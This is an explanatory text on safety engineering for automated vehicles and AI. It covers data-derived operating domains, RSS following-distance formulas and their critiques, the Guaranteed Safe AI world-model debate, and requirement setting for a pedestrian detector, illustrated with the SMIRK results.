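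The framework by Felske and colleagues starts from a six-layer model that the German research project PEGASUS developed for road traffic. The layers are road topology, infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Felske and colleagues add a seventh layer for the agricultural process. The developer describes the domain, separately derives scenarios from the seven layers, and compares the two. If a scenario contains a condition that the domain description does not mention, the developer revises either the description or the scenario and repeats the comparison. This can catch an omission unless the developer left the same condition out of both. The published demonstrations use constructed examples, so they show how to use the framework but not how many omissions it finds on a real farm.

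Felske and colleagues also describe a NATO standard for predicting where military vehicles can drive. It labels each terrain value as measured, inferred or notional. The same labels would improve any domain table. In the van's case, the site survey measured the gradients, but somebody assumed that 3 °C was enough margin against ice.

### Deriving a boundary from recorded states

Experts can usually give the range of a single parameter, but they have more trouble specifying relations between parameters that depend on complicated processes such as the weather. Some older systems also have years of records but no written operating domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the boundary from the records instead of defining it first, the usual approach. An earlier method, in *Data-centric Operational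 Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), also starts from data, but Christensen and colleagues object that its result may depend on the order of the records.

Their method treats each recorded state as a point with one coordinate per parameter. For the van, a state might consist of speed, light, rain and gradient. The method first puts all parameters on a common scale and merges duplicate records, because a thousand copies of one state provide no evidence about neighbouring states. It then places a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, around each remaining point. The kernel gives every possible state x an affinity to the recorded state, between 0 and 1:

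αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ × Σ (distance from xᵢ in each parameter ÷ kernel width in that parameter)²)

The affinity is 1 at the recorded state and falls towards 0 with distance. The method then combines the affinities to all N recorded states:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Suppose a new state differs from two recorded states in only one parameter, by one kernel width from the first and by two from the second. Its separate affinities are 0.61 and 0.14, and its combined affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.86, or about 0.66. Several nearby recorded states thus give a new state a higher combined affinity than one does, but it never exceeds 1.

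The method sets the kernel widths from the data, using the median distance, or gap, between each state and its nearest neighbour. For N states, the greatest possible width is √(ln N) median gaps, or about 2.6 gaps for 1,000 states. States with close neighbours get kernels near that width, and isolated states get much narrower ones. If a state's nearest neighbour is ten median gaps away in some parameter, its kernel in that parameter has only about 1 per cent of the greatest width. This is cautious, as one odd record should not add a large region to the domain, but it also means that a rare condition, such as the single foggy morning in a year of records, adds almost nothing.

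A state counts as inside the operating domain when its combined affinity reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers decide how often the boundary may wrongly exclude a valid state, then rank the valid states they held back by affinity. With a limit of 10 per cent and 99 held-back states, the threshold is the tenth lowest affinity. The next valid state then has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling below the threshold, provided that it comes from the same source as the held-back states. A stricter limit raises the minimum number of held-back states, which is 99 for a limit of 1 per cent. This method does not limit how many invalid states the boundary lets in.

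If some invalid states are known, the developers set a maximum affinity for them below the threshold, for example 0.01. The method finds the known invalid state with the highest affinity, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it by a fixed factor, and repeats this until every known invalid state is below the maximum. Christensen and colleagues prove that the procedure ends. It controls the boundary only at the points supplied, so an unsafe region that nobody has recorded or marked can remain inside the boundary.

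### Results for aircraft collision avoidance

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two simplified versions of ACAS X, a next-generation system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. One version advises on climbing and descending, the other on turning left or right. Earlier research had established the domain of each, which allowed a direct comparison. The vertical system's domain covers relative altitudes within 3,000 feet, climb or descent rates of the pilot's own aircraft up to 3,000 feet per minute, times to closest approach up to 40 seconds, and nine possible previous advisories.

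The researchers built one boundary for each system and tested it on a million samples. They drew half of the samples evenly from a region slightly larger than the known domain and made the other half by moving recorded states a short distance. Precision is the share of accepted samples that belong to the known domain, and recall is the share of samples in the known domain that the boundary accepts.

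| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test samples inside the known domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Threshold for a 10 per cent budget | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Precision at every threshold | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Recall at the lowest threshold tested | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| Recall at the 10 per cent threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |

The derived boundaries included very little from outside the known domain but excluded much of what was inside it. For the vertical system, about 322,000 of the 789,000 valid samples fell outside the boundary. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to the records, which contain no states from large parts of the known domain. Lowering the threshold hardly helps, because many valid samples are far from every recorded state.

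A boundary can meet its 10 per cent budget and still exclude 41 per cent of valid test samples, because the budget applies to future states that resemble the recorded ones, while half of the test samples were spread evenly over the whole domain. An assessor who sees only the budget could easily mistake it for the share of the real domain that the system loses.

Two simplifications in how the method measures distance further complicate the horizontal result. Bearings of 179 and −179 degrees differ by only 2 degrees, but the method treats them as 358 degrees apart, so states on one side do not support valid states on the other. The method also treats differences between the code numbers of previous advisories as distances. Christensen and colleagues report both simplifications but do not measure how much they reduce recall.

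The known domains are also plain boxes, with an independent range for each parameter. An expert can write down such a domain exactly in a few lines, so the aircraft study does not show whether the method can recover the relations between parameters that experts find hard to specify. The evidence for that comes from artificial shapes. For a domain made of two separate discs, the overlap between the derived and true regions was 0.855, where 1 is perfect agreement. The overlap for the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points, was 0.488. For a banana-shaped domain, the method's overlap was 0.775 and the convex hull's was 0.338.

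In two dimensions, standard statistical methods ranked states about as well as the new method or slightly better. The new method's advantage is that it always produces the same boundary from the same records, whatever their order. The choice of threshold becomes critical when there are more parameters. In a five-parameter test with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86 per cent of the samples outside the true domain. With calibrated thresholds, it excluded at least 93 per cent of such samples in a set of tests that included this five-parameter domain.

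To test the correction for known invalid states separately, the researchers declared part of the vertical system's domain off limits. This region covered altitude differences of up to 300 feet with no more than 8 seconds until the closest approach. They built the boundary from 20,000 states outside the region and measured how often the boundary accepted held-out points inside the region.

| Method | Share of excluded points accepted |
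|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.547 |
| Kernel method | 0.042 |
| Kernel method after correction | 0.0055 |

Out of 10,000 points in the forbidden region, the hull would accept 5,470, the kernel method 420 and the corrected version 55. The hull does badly because the region is surrounded by valid states and the hull cannot have a hole. The correction took 4,389 steps, changed 235 kernels and used 62,192 known points from the region. Few developers will have that many examples of what they want to exclude. A real collision avoidance system could also hardly exclude this region, since its purpose is to handle aircraft that are close together and seconds from meeting. The result is good evidence about the geometry of the method, but it is little help in choosing what to exclude.

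### Dense data and safe operation

The main limit, which Christensen and colleagues state themselves, is that the derived boundary shows where operational data are dense rather than which conditions are safe. During trials with a safety driver, for example, the delivery van might record hundreds of trips at 40 km/h on wet nights without anybody stepping into the road. The kernel method would wrongly place these conditions well inside the domain, and more trips of the same kind would strengthen that conclusion. The braking calculation places them outside, because the van would still be travelling at about 27 km/h when it hit a pedestrian 10 metres ahead.

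The method can also exclude conditions wrongly. If the van never happened to drive on a dry August day at 33 °C, the method may exclude such days, although nothing about them affects the brakes or the detector. The method is also limited to the parameters in the records, so a boundary built from speed, light and rain cannot exclude steep roads, however many records there are. Experts must still choose the parameters, even when the limits come from the data.

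Christensen and colleagues therefore offer the derived domain as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case, not as a replacement for expert domains. They also define two domains as similar if the system produces the same set of outputs in both. This definition helps little in comparing an expert's boundary with a derived one. The vertical system has nine possible advisories, so a small part of its domain would count as similar to the whole as long as all nine occur there. They acknowledge that the definition ignores meaning, frequency and safety.

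Precision and recall are more useful for that comparison, and the individual disagreements are more useful still. If the expert's table includes a condition that is missing from the data, as in 41 per cent of the vertical system's valid samples, the team has no operating experience to support its claim and can either collect data or narrow the claim. If the data include a condition that the table excludes, either the expert was too strict or somebody has been operating the system outside its limits. The wet nights at 40 km/h would be a disagreement of this second kind, and a reviewer could trace them to individual trips.

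An expert's table is easier to challenge than a boundary made of 622,110 kernels. A site manager can read the van's eleven rows and object that delivery lorries drop gravel near the north gate. Nobody can read the kernel boundary that way, although anybody with the same records and settings can reproduce it. A practical advantage of the kernel boundary over a table of yes-or-no limits is that the affinity falls gradually, so an operator can get a warning before the system leaves its domain.

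### The costs of a narrow and a wide domain

A narrow domain needs less evidence. Two surfaces, two light levels and five types of road user give the van's team 20 combinations to test. At 500 encounters each, that is 10,000 encounters. Adding snow as a third surface raises the total to 15,000, and all 5,000 additional encounters have to take place on snow. With 15 snowy days a year and 50 encounters a day, collecting them at the business park would take more than six years. To finish sooner, the team would have to test at a colder site or in a simulator, and then show that the results apply to the park.

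But every limit also adds a situation in which the van has to stop or hand over control. If the limit is 5 mm of rain per hour and rain exceeds it on 40 afternoons a year, the van interrupts its work 40 times, and a van that stops in a lane can cause a collision. Frequent interruptions also give the operator a reason to ignore the limit. A very narrow domain can also make a safety record look better than it is if the developer leaves out collisions that happen as the van is leaving the domain.

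The team can often widen one limit by tightening another. Suppose it wants to allow rain of up to 10 mm per hour, and tests show that the detector's daytime range then falls from 16 metres to 12. The van could no longer stop in time at 40 km/h, but it could at 34 km/h. The team can therefore raise the rain limit by adding another conditional statement that lowers the speed limit to 34 km/h in heavier rain, though deliveries will be slower on wet afternoons.

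## Stating assumptions about how others behave

The delivery van's domain table lists the road users the van may meet, but not what they may do. A lorry ahead could brake in more ways than anyone can test. Developers can instead assume a limit, for example that no vehicle ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s², and prove that the van avoids a collision whatever the lorry does within that limit. The proof applies only if the assumption is true, so a reviewer has to examine both.

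The best-known method of this kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), proposed by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper from the driving technology company Mobileye. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot rule out a crash, because its neighbours could drive into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident and can cope with other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It has five rules:

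1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on right of way when another driver fails to yield it.
4. Take extra care where other road users may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing a different one.

### The minimum following distance

The first rule requires a safe gap between two cars in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the assumptions allow while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes only as hard as it is certain to manage. The calculation uses six quantities:

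- v_r is the speed of the rear car.
- v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time.
- b_min is the weakest braking the rear car applies afterwards.
- b_max is the strongest braking the front car applies.

During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then needs a further (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min to stop. The front car stops within v_f² / 2b_max. The gap has to make up the difference:

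d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates by up to 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. If we assume the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. If we assume it brakes at no more than 6 m/s², it needs at least 33.3 metres to stop instead of 25, and the required gap falls to about 32.0 metres. Changing only the assumption about the front car's braking therefore changes the required gap by more than 8 metres.

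| Assumed limit on the front car's braking | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour, if each is 5 m long |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| No limit | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

With no assumed limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the rear car has to treat it as if it were already standing still. But a low limit risks a collision. If the rear car keeps a gap of 32 metres and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², harder than assumed, the rear car can hit it at about 29 km/h.

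When the gap is shorter than d_min, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. Its acceleration must not exceed a during the response time, and it must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is long enough or it has stopped. They prove by induction that this prevents a rear-end collision. Each time the gap becomes too short, the proper response brings the car to a safe gap or a standstill without a crash, and the same argument applies from there. The car therefore only has to compare the present gap with d_min, rather than predict the next ten minutes of traffic. It can do this separately for each vehicle around it and then follow the strictest result. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a machine-checked proof of the rule and carries it over to Python code for simulation.

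The proof does not depend on how the car normally chooses its actions, which makes the method attractive for learned systems. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an arrangement in which an advanced controller drives while the gap is long enough, and a backup controller makes the proper response when it is not. The advanced controller can be an unverified neural network. But *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that nobody can guarantee the first rule if the car's sensors miss the vehicle ahead, and perception is often the learned part.

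The method also works outside road traffic. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to space aircraft in urban air corridors, with the aircraft behind slowing at a comfortable rate.

### Choosing the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the limits, because these limits determine what every driver may assume about others. The engineering association IEEE took up part of this task in its standard 2846, published in April 2022. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard gives a minimum set of assumptions that developers have to consider in their safety models about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. It does not require developers to use RSS.

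The assumptions are bounds on how others behave. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) gives examples such as a maximum speed and a minimum deceleration, and derives values for the bounds from traffic data. A minimum deceleration matters when two cars approach each other, because each relies on the other to brake. With the earlier values, two cars approaching at 20 m/s each need about 131 metres between them if both brake at 4 m/s² or more.

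Developers still have to choose the values for these assumptions. A companion document, IEEE 3321, offers ways to choose values for a given scenario, update them as it unfolds and check them against the safety model's output, according to the summary in IEEE (2024). IEEE's working group has also completed 2846a-2025, an amendment to the main standard, which it lists as pending publication.

"Reasonably foreseeable" can be defined numerically. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) fits a statistical distribution to 1,300 recorded cases of a vehicle ahead slowing down. With a threshold of 0.1 events per hour, decelerations of up to 2.34 m/s² count as foreseeable. That value would be dangerously low as b_max. Even after a correction for a rear car that brakes harder than the front one, the required gap at 72 km/h would be only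 about 2 metres, and the rear car would meet harder braking than assumed about once every ten hours. A limit used in a safety proof needs a much lower threshold and a justification for it.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which defends RSS, presents the model's parameters as a way to balance safety and usefulness according to what a society expects. Adapting a car's following gap to local traffic is sensible, since other drivers will cut into a gap they find too long. But local custom doesn't affect how hard the car ahead can brake, so a town where everyone drives close together may simply have more rear-end collisions.

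### Ice, slopes and unknown brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies a case that the formula misses. The formula's proof assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear car. Suppose instead that an old lorry in front can brake at only 4 m/s², while the car behind brakes at 8 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the formula gives a required gap of zero, because it compares only the final positions and the car needs less distance to stop than the lorry. But the car is still accelerating while the lorry is already slowing, so the car needs a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid hitting it. The paper adds a second calculation for such cases.

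Their broader criticism is that nobody knows the braking limits exactly. Friction depends on the tyres and the patch of road beneath them. The front car may be braking on a cleared track while the rear car's tyres are on ice. Brakes get hot, wet or worn, and owners fit better tyres. Cornering uses some of the grip available for braking. On a 10 per cent downhill slope, both cars in the first example lose about 1 m/s² of braking, which raises the required gap from 40 metres to about 55.

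Koopman and colleagues calculated following gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), using the worst case within each band of braking ability. When both cars brake well, the gap is 40.5 metres. It rises to 338 metres if the rear car can brake at only 0.1 to 0.3 g, where 1 g is 9.8 m/s², and to 727 metres if the rear car is on ice and the front car's braking has no upper limit. A car that always allowed for the worst of these cases would have to keep the 727-metre gap even on a dry summer day.

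Weast worked at Intel, which funded the research and ran a test fleet with Mobileye, so the criticism came from people who wanted RSS to succeed. They propose dividing the operating domain into small pieces, or micro-ODDs, such as a flat, dry road or an icy hill. Engineers prove safety within each piece using that piece's worst case, and the car switches between pieces as conditions change. This reduces the uncertainty to whether the car has chosen the right piece but, as Koopman and colleagues acknowledge, does not remove it. The car can base that choice on indirect evidence. For example, when the temperature is near freezing, it can assume a bridge is icy before any sensor detects ice.

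The same approach can handle people the sensors cannot see. To be able to stop for a child stepping out 5 metres ahead, the van could drive no faster than about 25 km/h on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues argue that assuming every parked car hides such a child would cause permanent gridlock. They would lower the speed when there are children nearby, and lower it much further when a ball rolls into the street. The assumption then depends on a risk estimate that the proof does not cover.

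Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already allowed for different parameters on wet, icy or snowy roads. *VLM-CASE* (2026) builds such an adjustment into the formula, using a vision-language model (a network that interprets images and text) to adapt the distance to the conditions. It sets the rear car's braking to the friction coefficient times g, up to the mechanical limit of the brakes, and adds a margin that grows with speed and poor visibility. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the gap in the first example rises to about 60 metres before the margin is added. The front car's braking limit stays the same, so the formula also covers the case where one car is on a cleared track and the other is on ice.

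This answers the criticism if the friction estimate is right. Suppose the model mistakes black ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, for wet asphalt, with a coefficient of 0.5. Before the margin is added, the formula then gives a gap of 30 metres when the car needs 210. The proof is still correct, but one of its assumptions now comes from a learned component.

Some events exceed any reasonable limit, such as a boulder stopping the car ahead or spilled cargo making the road slippery during braking. For these events, the 2020 defence of RSS relies on the fifth rule, which requires the car to avoid an accident if it can. The rule is good guidance for a driver, but it does not guarantee that the accident can be avoided. The harm to the victim is also the same whether or not the automated car was to blame. A regulator who limits deaths per million kilometres therefore still needs to know how often the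 assumptions fail.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general form of the idea with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. In the following-distance example, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on both cars, the specification is that the gap never reaches zero, and the verifier checks the induction proof.

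Each part can be stronger or weaker. World models range from none at all, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal testing to proofs short enough for a person to check. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Level 8 requires a known bound on how much the testing has left uncovered.

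Some researchers doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They propose specifying a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for every one of them. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), for example, the car in front may brake at any rate up to 8 m/s², so developers don't need to know why or how often drivers brake.

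The approach can also avoid some vague terms. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole vehicle when they cannot define correct behaviour for its object detector. Requiring the emergency brake to react to solid objects instead of pedestrians moves the specification closer to vehicle safety. For a complete car, they suggest a full specification within stated scenarios and a smaller core specification outside them.

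### The dispute over world models

Critics object that such a proof concerns a model and not the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs, but nobody proved that the lander would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

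Dickson also doubts that people can build the necessary models or measure the starting conditions. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would need biology comparable to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

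Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct if it does. Ammann calls a model a sound overapproximation if it includes everything that can happen, and perhaps more. Such a model does not need complete data about the starting conditions. If observations during operation contradict the model, a monitor can switch to a more cautious backup.

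A narrower specification can also avoid much of the modelling. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, explains in the comments on Ammann's post that the proposal for DNA synthesis machines was for a biosafety board to approve a list of safe sequences and for the machine to provably refuse all others. This would not require predicting what each sequence does to a human body, which answers the objection about simulating 36 trillion cells. The board would make the biological judgement instead, and its list could still be wrong.

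Overapproximation has the same difficulty as the 727-metre gap. A model that allows for everything is sound, but a system that has to be safe in it may be unable to do anything useful. Another commenter, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, calls the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". That is too harsh for braking cars, because friction and brakes keep the limits fairly narrow. The criticism is much more convincing for an AI system that talks to people. Another commenter asks how anyone would overapproximate human psychology, and nobody who replies offers a method.

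Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because the AI needs to predict only the consequences of its own plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan it might try. People would also have to obtain and check the AI's model before they could rely on it.

Their better argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Road testing, for example, assumes that future traffic will resemble the traffic in the tests, which is hard to check in advance. If a world model includes a braking limit of 8 m/s², however, a single recording of a car braking at 9 m/s² shows that the limit is wrong.

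Stating an assumption explicitly also lets developers calculate how reliable it has to be. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that makes ten decisions per second makes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability that the proof holds for the whole hour is only about 96.5 per cent. Limiting the chance of a broken assumption to one in a million per hour would require an ε of about 3 in 100 billion. A broken assumption does not always cause a crash, but nobody could confirm a figure that small with a few months of driving.

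### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work makes the verifier less dependent on convenient assumptions. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that a software agent breaks a security policy when the detectors enforcing the policy sometimes fail. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 per cent of messages containing personal data. Both will miss 0.01 per cent of these messages if their errors are independent, but 1 per cent if they fail on the same messages. The bound holds however the errors are correlated, though somebody still has to measure the detectors' error rates under realistic conditions.

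Work on learned world models is less advanced. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse, and cites earlier research in which a learned model's error could be measured. It sets out a research programme but does not demonstrate a guarantee in an open context.

The largest practical test is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple directed before Ammann. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million intended for that team to tools for modelling and proof.

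In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann expects AI agents to make proofs much easier to produce, and notes that trust will then depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Even if an agent can write the following-distance proof, the proof does not determine whether to assume braking of 6 or 8 m/s².

The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. Engineers can write down a program's rules much more completely than they can describe a street, so success there would provide little evidence about open contexts. Ammann plans to move on to physical systems, such as energy grids and transport, as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

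## Turning a vague purpose into testable requirements

Work on an emergency brake often starts from a phrase like "detect pedestrians." The phrase belongs to the intended purpose, the part of people's wishes that somebody has written down. It has no exact meaning, unlike speed and braking, which are defined precisely enough for engineers to prove that a following distance is safe. Before anyone can test a detector against the phrase, the developers have to decide who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and in what light the detector must find them, and how reliably.

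### Rules for recognising a pedestrian

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, consider two rules for identifying pedestrians. Under the first, anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This rule misses people in wheelchairs, people with one arm and people whose heads are hidden behind something. Under the second, anything at least 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian. This rule excludes lamp posts but not litter bins, and wrongly excludes a carnival performer on stilts.

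Adding rules does not solve the problem. A rule for wheelchair users has to include a description of what a wheelchair looks like. Someone in a bear costume has no visible face or hands, and a woman pushing a bicycle does not have the outline of a walker or a cyclist. The rules also rely on words such as "leg" and "arm", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. A jointed stick-figure model that software can fit to an image helps, but developers still have to train such models partly from examples.

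Salay and Czarnecki also counted how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, remain usable under different conditions. They gave more weight to methods the standard recommends more strongly. Without a specification, only about half of each remain, even if people can understand how the software works. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, about a quarter of the verification methods and 97 per cent of the testing methods remain. So for a neural network, the main benefit of a specification is that engineers can test against it.

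### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write the strongest partial specification they can and cover the rest with requirements on the data. A partial specification is a constraint that every answer must satisfy but that does not determine every answer. The two rules above are examples. Others describe changes that should not affect the answer. For example, a pedestrian is still a pedestrian in snow, in poor light or in another part of the image. A constraint can also be statistical. The known distribution of people's heights can show that a data set contains hardly any children, although it cannot settle whether one shape is a person.

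Developers can use these constraints to choose training images, guide training, verify the finished model and check its answers in operation. But the constraints need limits. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, moving an image's content one pixel to the right should not change the answer, but 752 such moves in an image 752 pixels wide push the pedestrian out of the picture. Enough snow also hides any pedestrian, so someone has to decide how much snow the detector must cope with.

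Constraints based on context can exclude people the detector should find. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a pedestrian must be within some distance of the road and cannot be in a shop window, where the figure may be a mannequin. If the team sets the distance at 10 metres, the detector may ignore a child 15 metres from the road who is running towards it at 4 metres per second and will reach it in under four seconds.

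### Labelling instructions as hidden specifications

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports that developers commonly obtain a partial specification by defining the training data and what they must cover. Much of the specification's meaning then comes from the instructions given to the people who label the images.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a detector that has to place every pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position. Labellers need to know which part of the body to mark, and the guidance suggests the part closest to the roadway. For someone 60 cm wide, that is 30 cm from the middle of the body, so marking the middle instead would use up more than half the tolerance before the detector made any error. The rule leaves open whether a bicycle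 counts as part of the woman pushing it, which matters because its front wheel may be a metre ahead of her.

Disagreement between labellers can matter as much as the labelling rule. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled medical images. The same model had 30 per cent fewer errors when scored against labels the specialists reached by settling their disagreements case by case than against labels decided by majority vote. A safety engineer should review labelling instructions like any other requirement, and the team should repeat its tests when the instructions change.

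### From a phrase to a measurable requirement

AMLAS is a method for building a safety case for a learned component. In its pedestrian example, the initial requirement is that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, its object detection must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. This specifies a distance and a location, but it leaves out anyone who crosses elsewhere.

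The next version limits the size of bounding boxes, the rectangles that a detector draws around objects. No box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. An engineer can measure this, but a detector would pass even if it drew no boxes at all, or drew them only around people's heads. Hawkins and colleagues therefore add performance requirements, such as finding any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 93 per cent and locating them to within 5 pixels. They also add robustness requirements, under which the detector must work in the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

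Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency brake for a simulated car, and published the whole safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK's radar detects objects the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks a camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects anything unlike the training images. The operating domain is simple: country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

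In practice, "pedestrian" meant eight figures from the simulator's catalogue: six adults in various clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. All were upright, because the requirements exclude people sitting or lying on the road. The table gives the main requirements and the results on images that the developers had kept out of training.

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% |
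| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 2.3% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst |

The fourth row is a failure, although Borg and colleagues report it as a pass. They require 99 per cent of five-image runs to contain no more than one miss, which allows 1 per cent to fail, but their results use a limit of 3 per cent. This requirement matters because a miss rate per image is ambiguous. A detector with a 7 per cent miss rate may briefly miss each person, or it may never detect 7 per cent of people.

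The figure in the first row depends on which images are counted. Borg and colleagues divided the correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Among images that did contain one, SMIRK found the pedestrian 98 per cent of the time. Borg and colleagues took the limit of 93 per cent from the AMLAS example and checked that it worked for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions.

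SMIRK also changed the size tolerance. In AMLAS the 10 per cent limit applies to the detector's boxes, but in SMIRK it applies to the labels. SMIRK's boxes only need an overlap of 0.5 with the label, where overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a box is 10 per cent too large in both dimensions, its overlap is 0.83, and if it is 41 per cent too large in both, it still just passes. The looser limit is reasonable at long range. With SMIRK's camera, a person half a metre wide is fewer than 6 pixels wide at 80 metres, so a box one pixel too wide would break the 10 per cent limit.

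### The road worker in the SMIRK results

SMIRK needed the anomaly detector to meet its limit on false detections. Within 80 metres, the detector cut false detections from 330 to 23, mostly by rejecting pyramids that the network had classified as people and poorly fitting boxes around distant children. But within 50 metres, it raised the number of missed pedestrians from 165 to 2,927.

Most of the additional misses involved the construction worker. The test images show him, a woman in business clothes and a boy, none of whom appears in the training images. The anomaly detector rejected the worker in 2,546 images where the network had found him, compared with 203 images of the boy and 13 of the woman. All these rejections happened within 50 metres. If the three figures appear equally often at that range, SMIRK missed the worker in about 9 per cent of the images of him, which is above the 7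 per cent limit that SMIRK met only on average. Borg and colleagues include children and partly visible pedestrians in their log of known errors, but not the worker.

SMIRK's requirement to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance conflicts with its requirement to reject input that does not resemble the training data. Reporting a miss rate for each type of person would have revealed this conflict. It would also have drawn attention to people at the edge of the image and only partly in view, whom SMIRK missed 22 per cent of the time.

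The requirement for the whole system also has a gap, because SMIRK has to start braking when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent but does not have to avoid it. In 25 simulated encounters, it started braking every time and still hit the pedestrian twice. In one case the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h.

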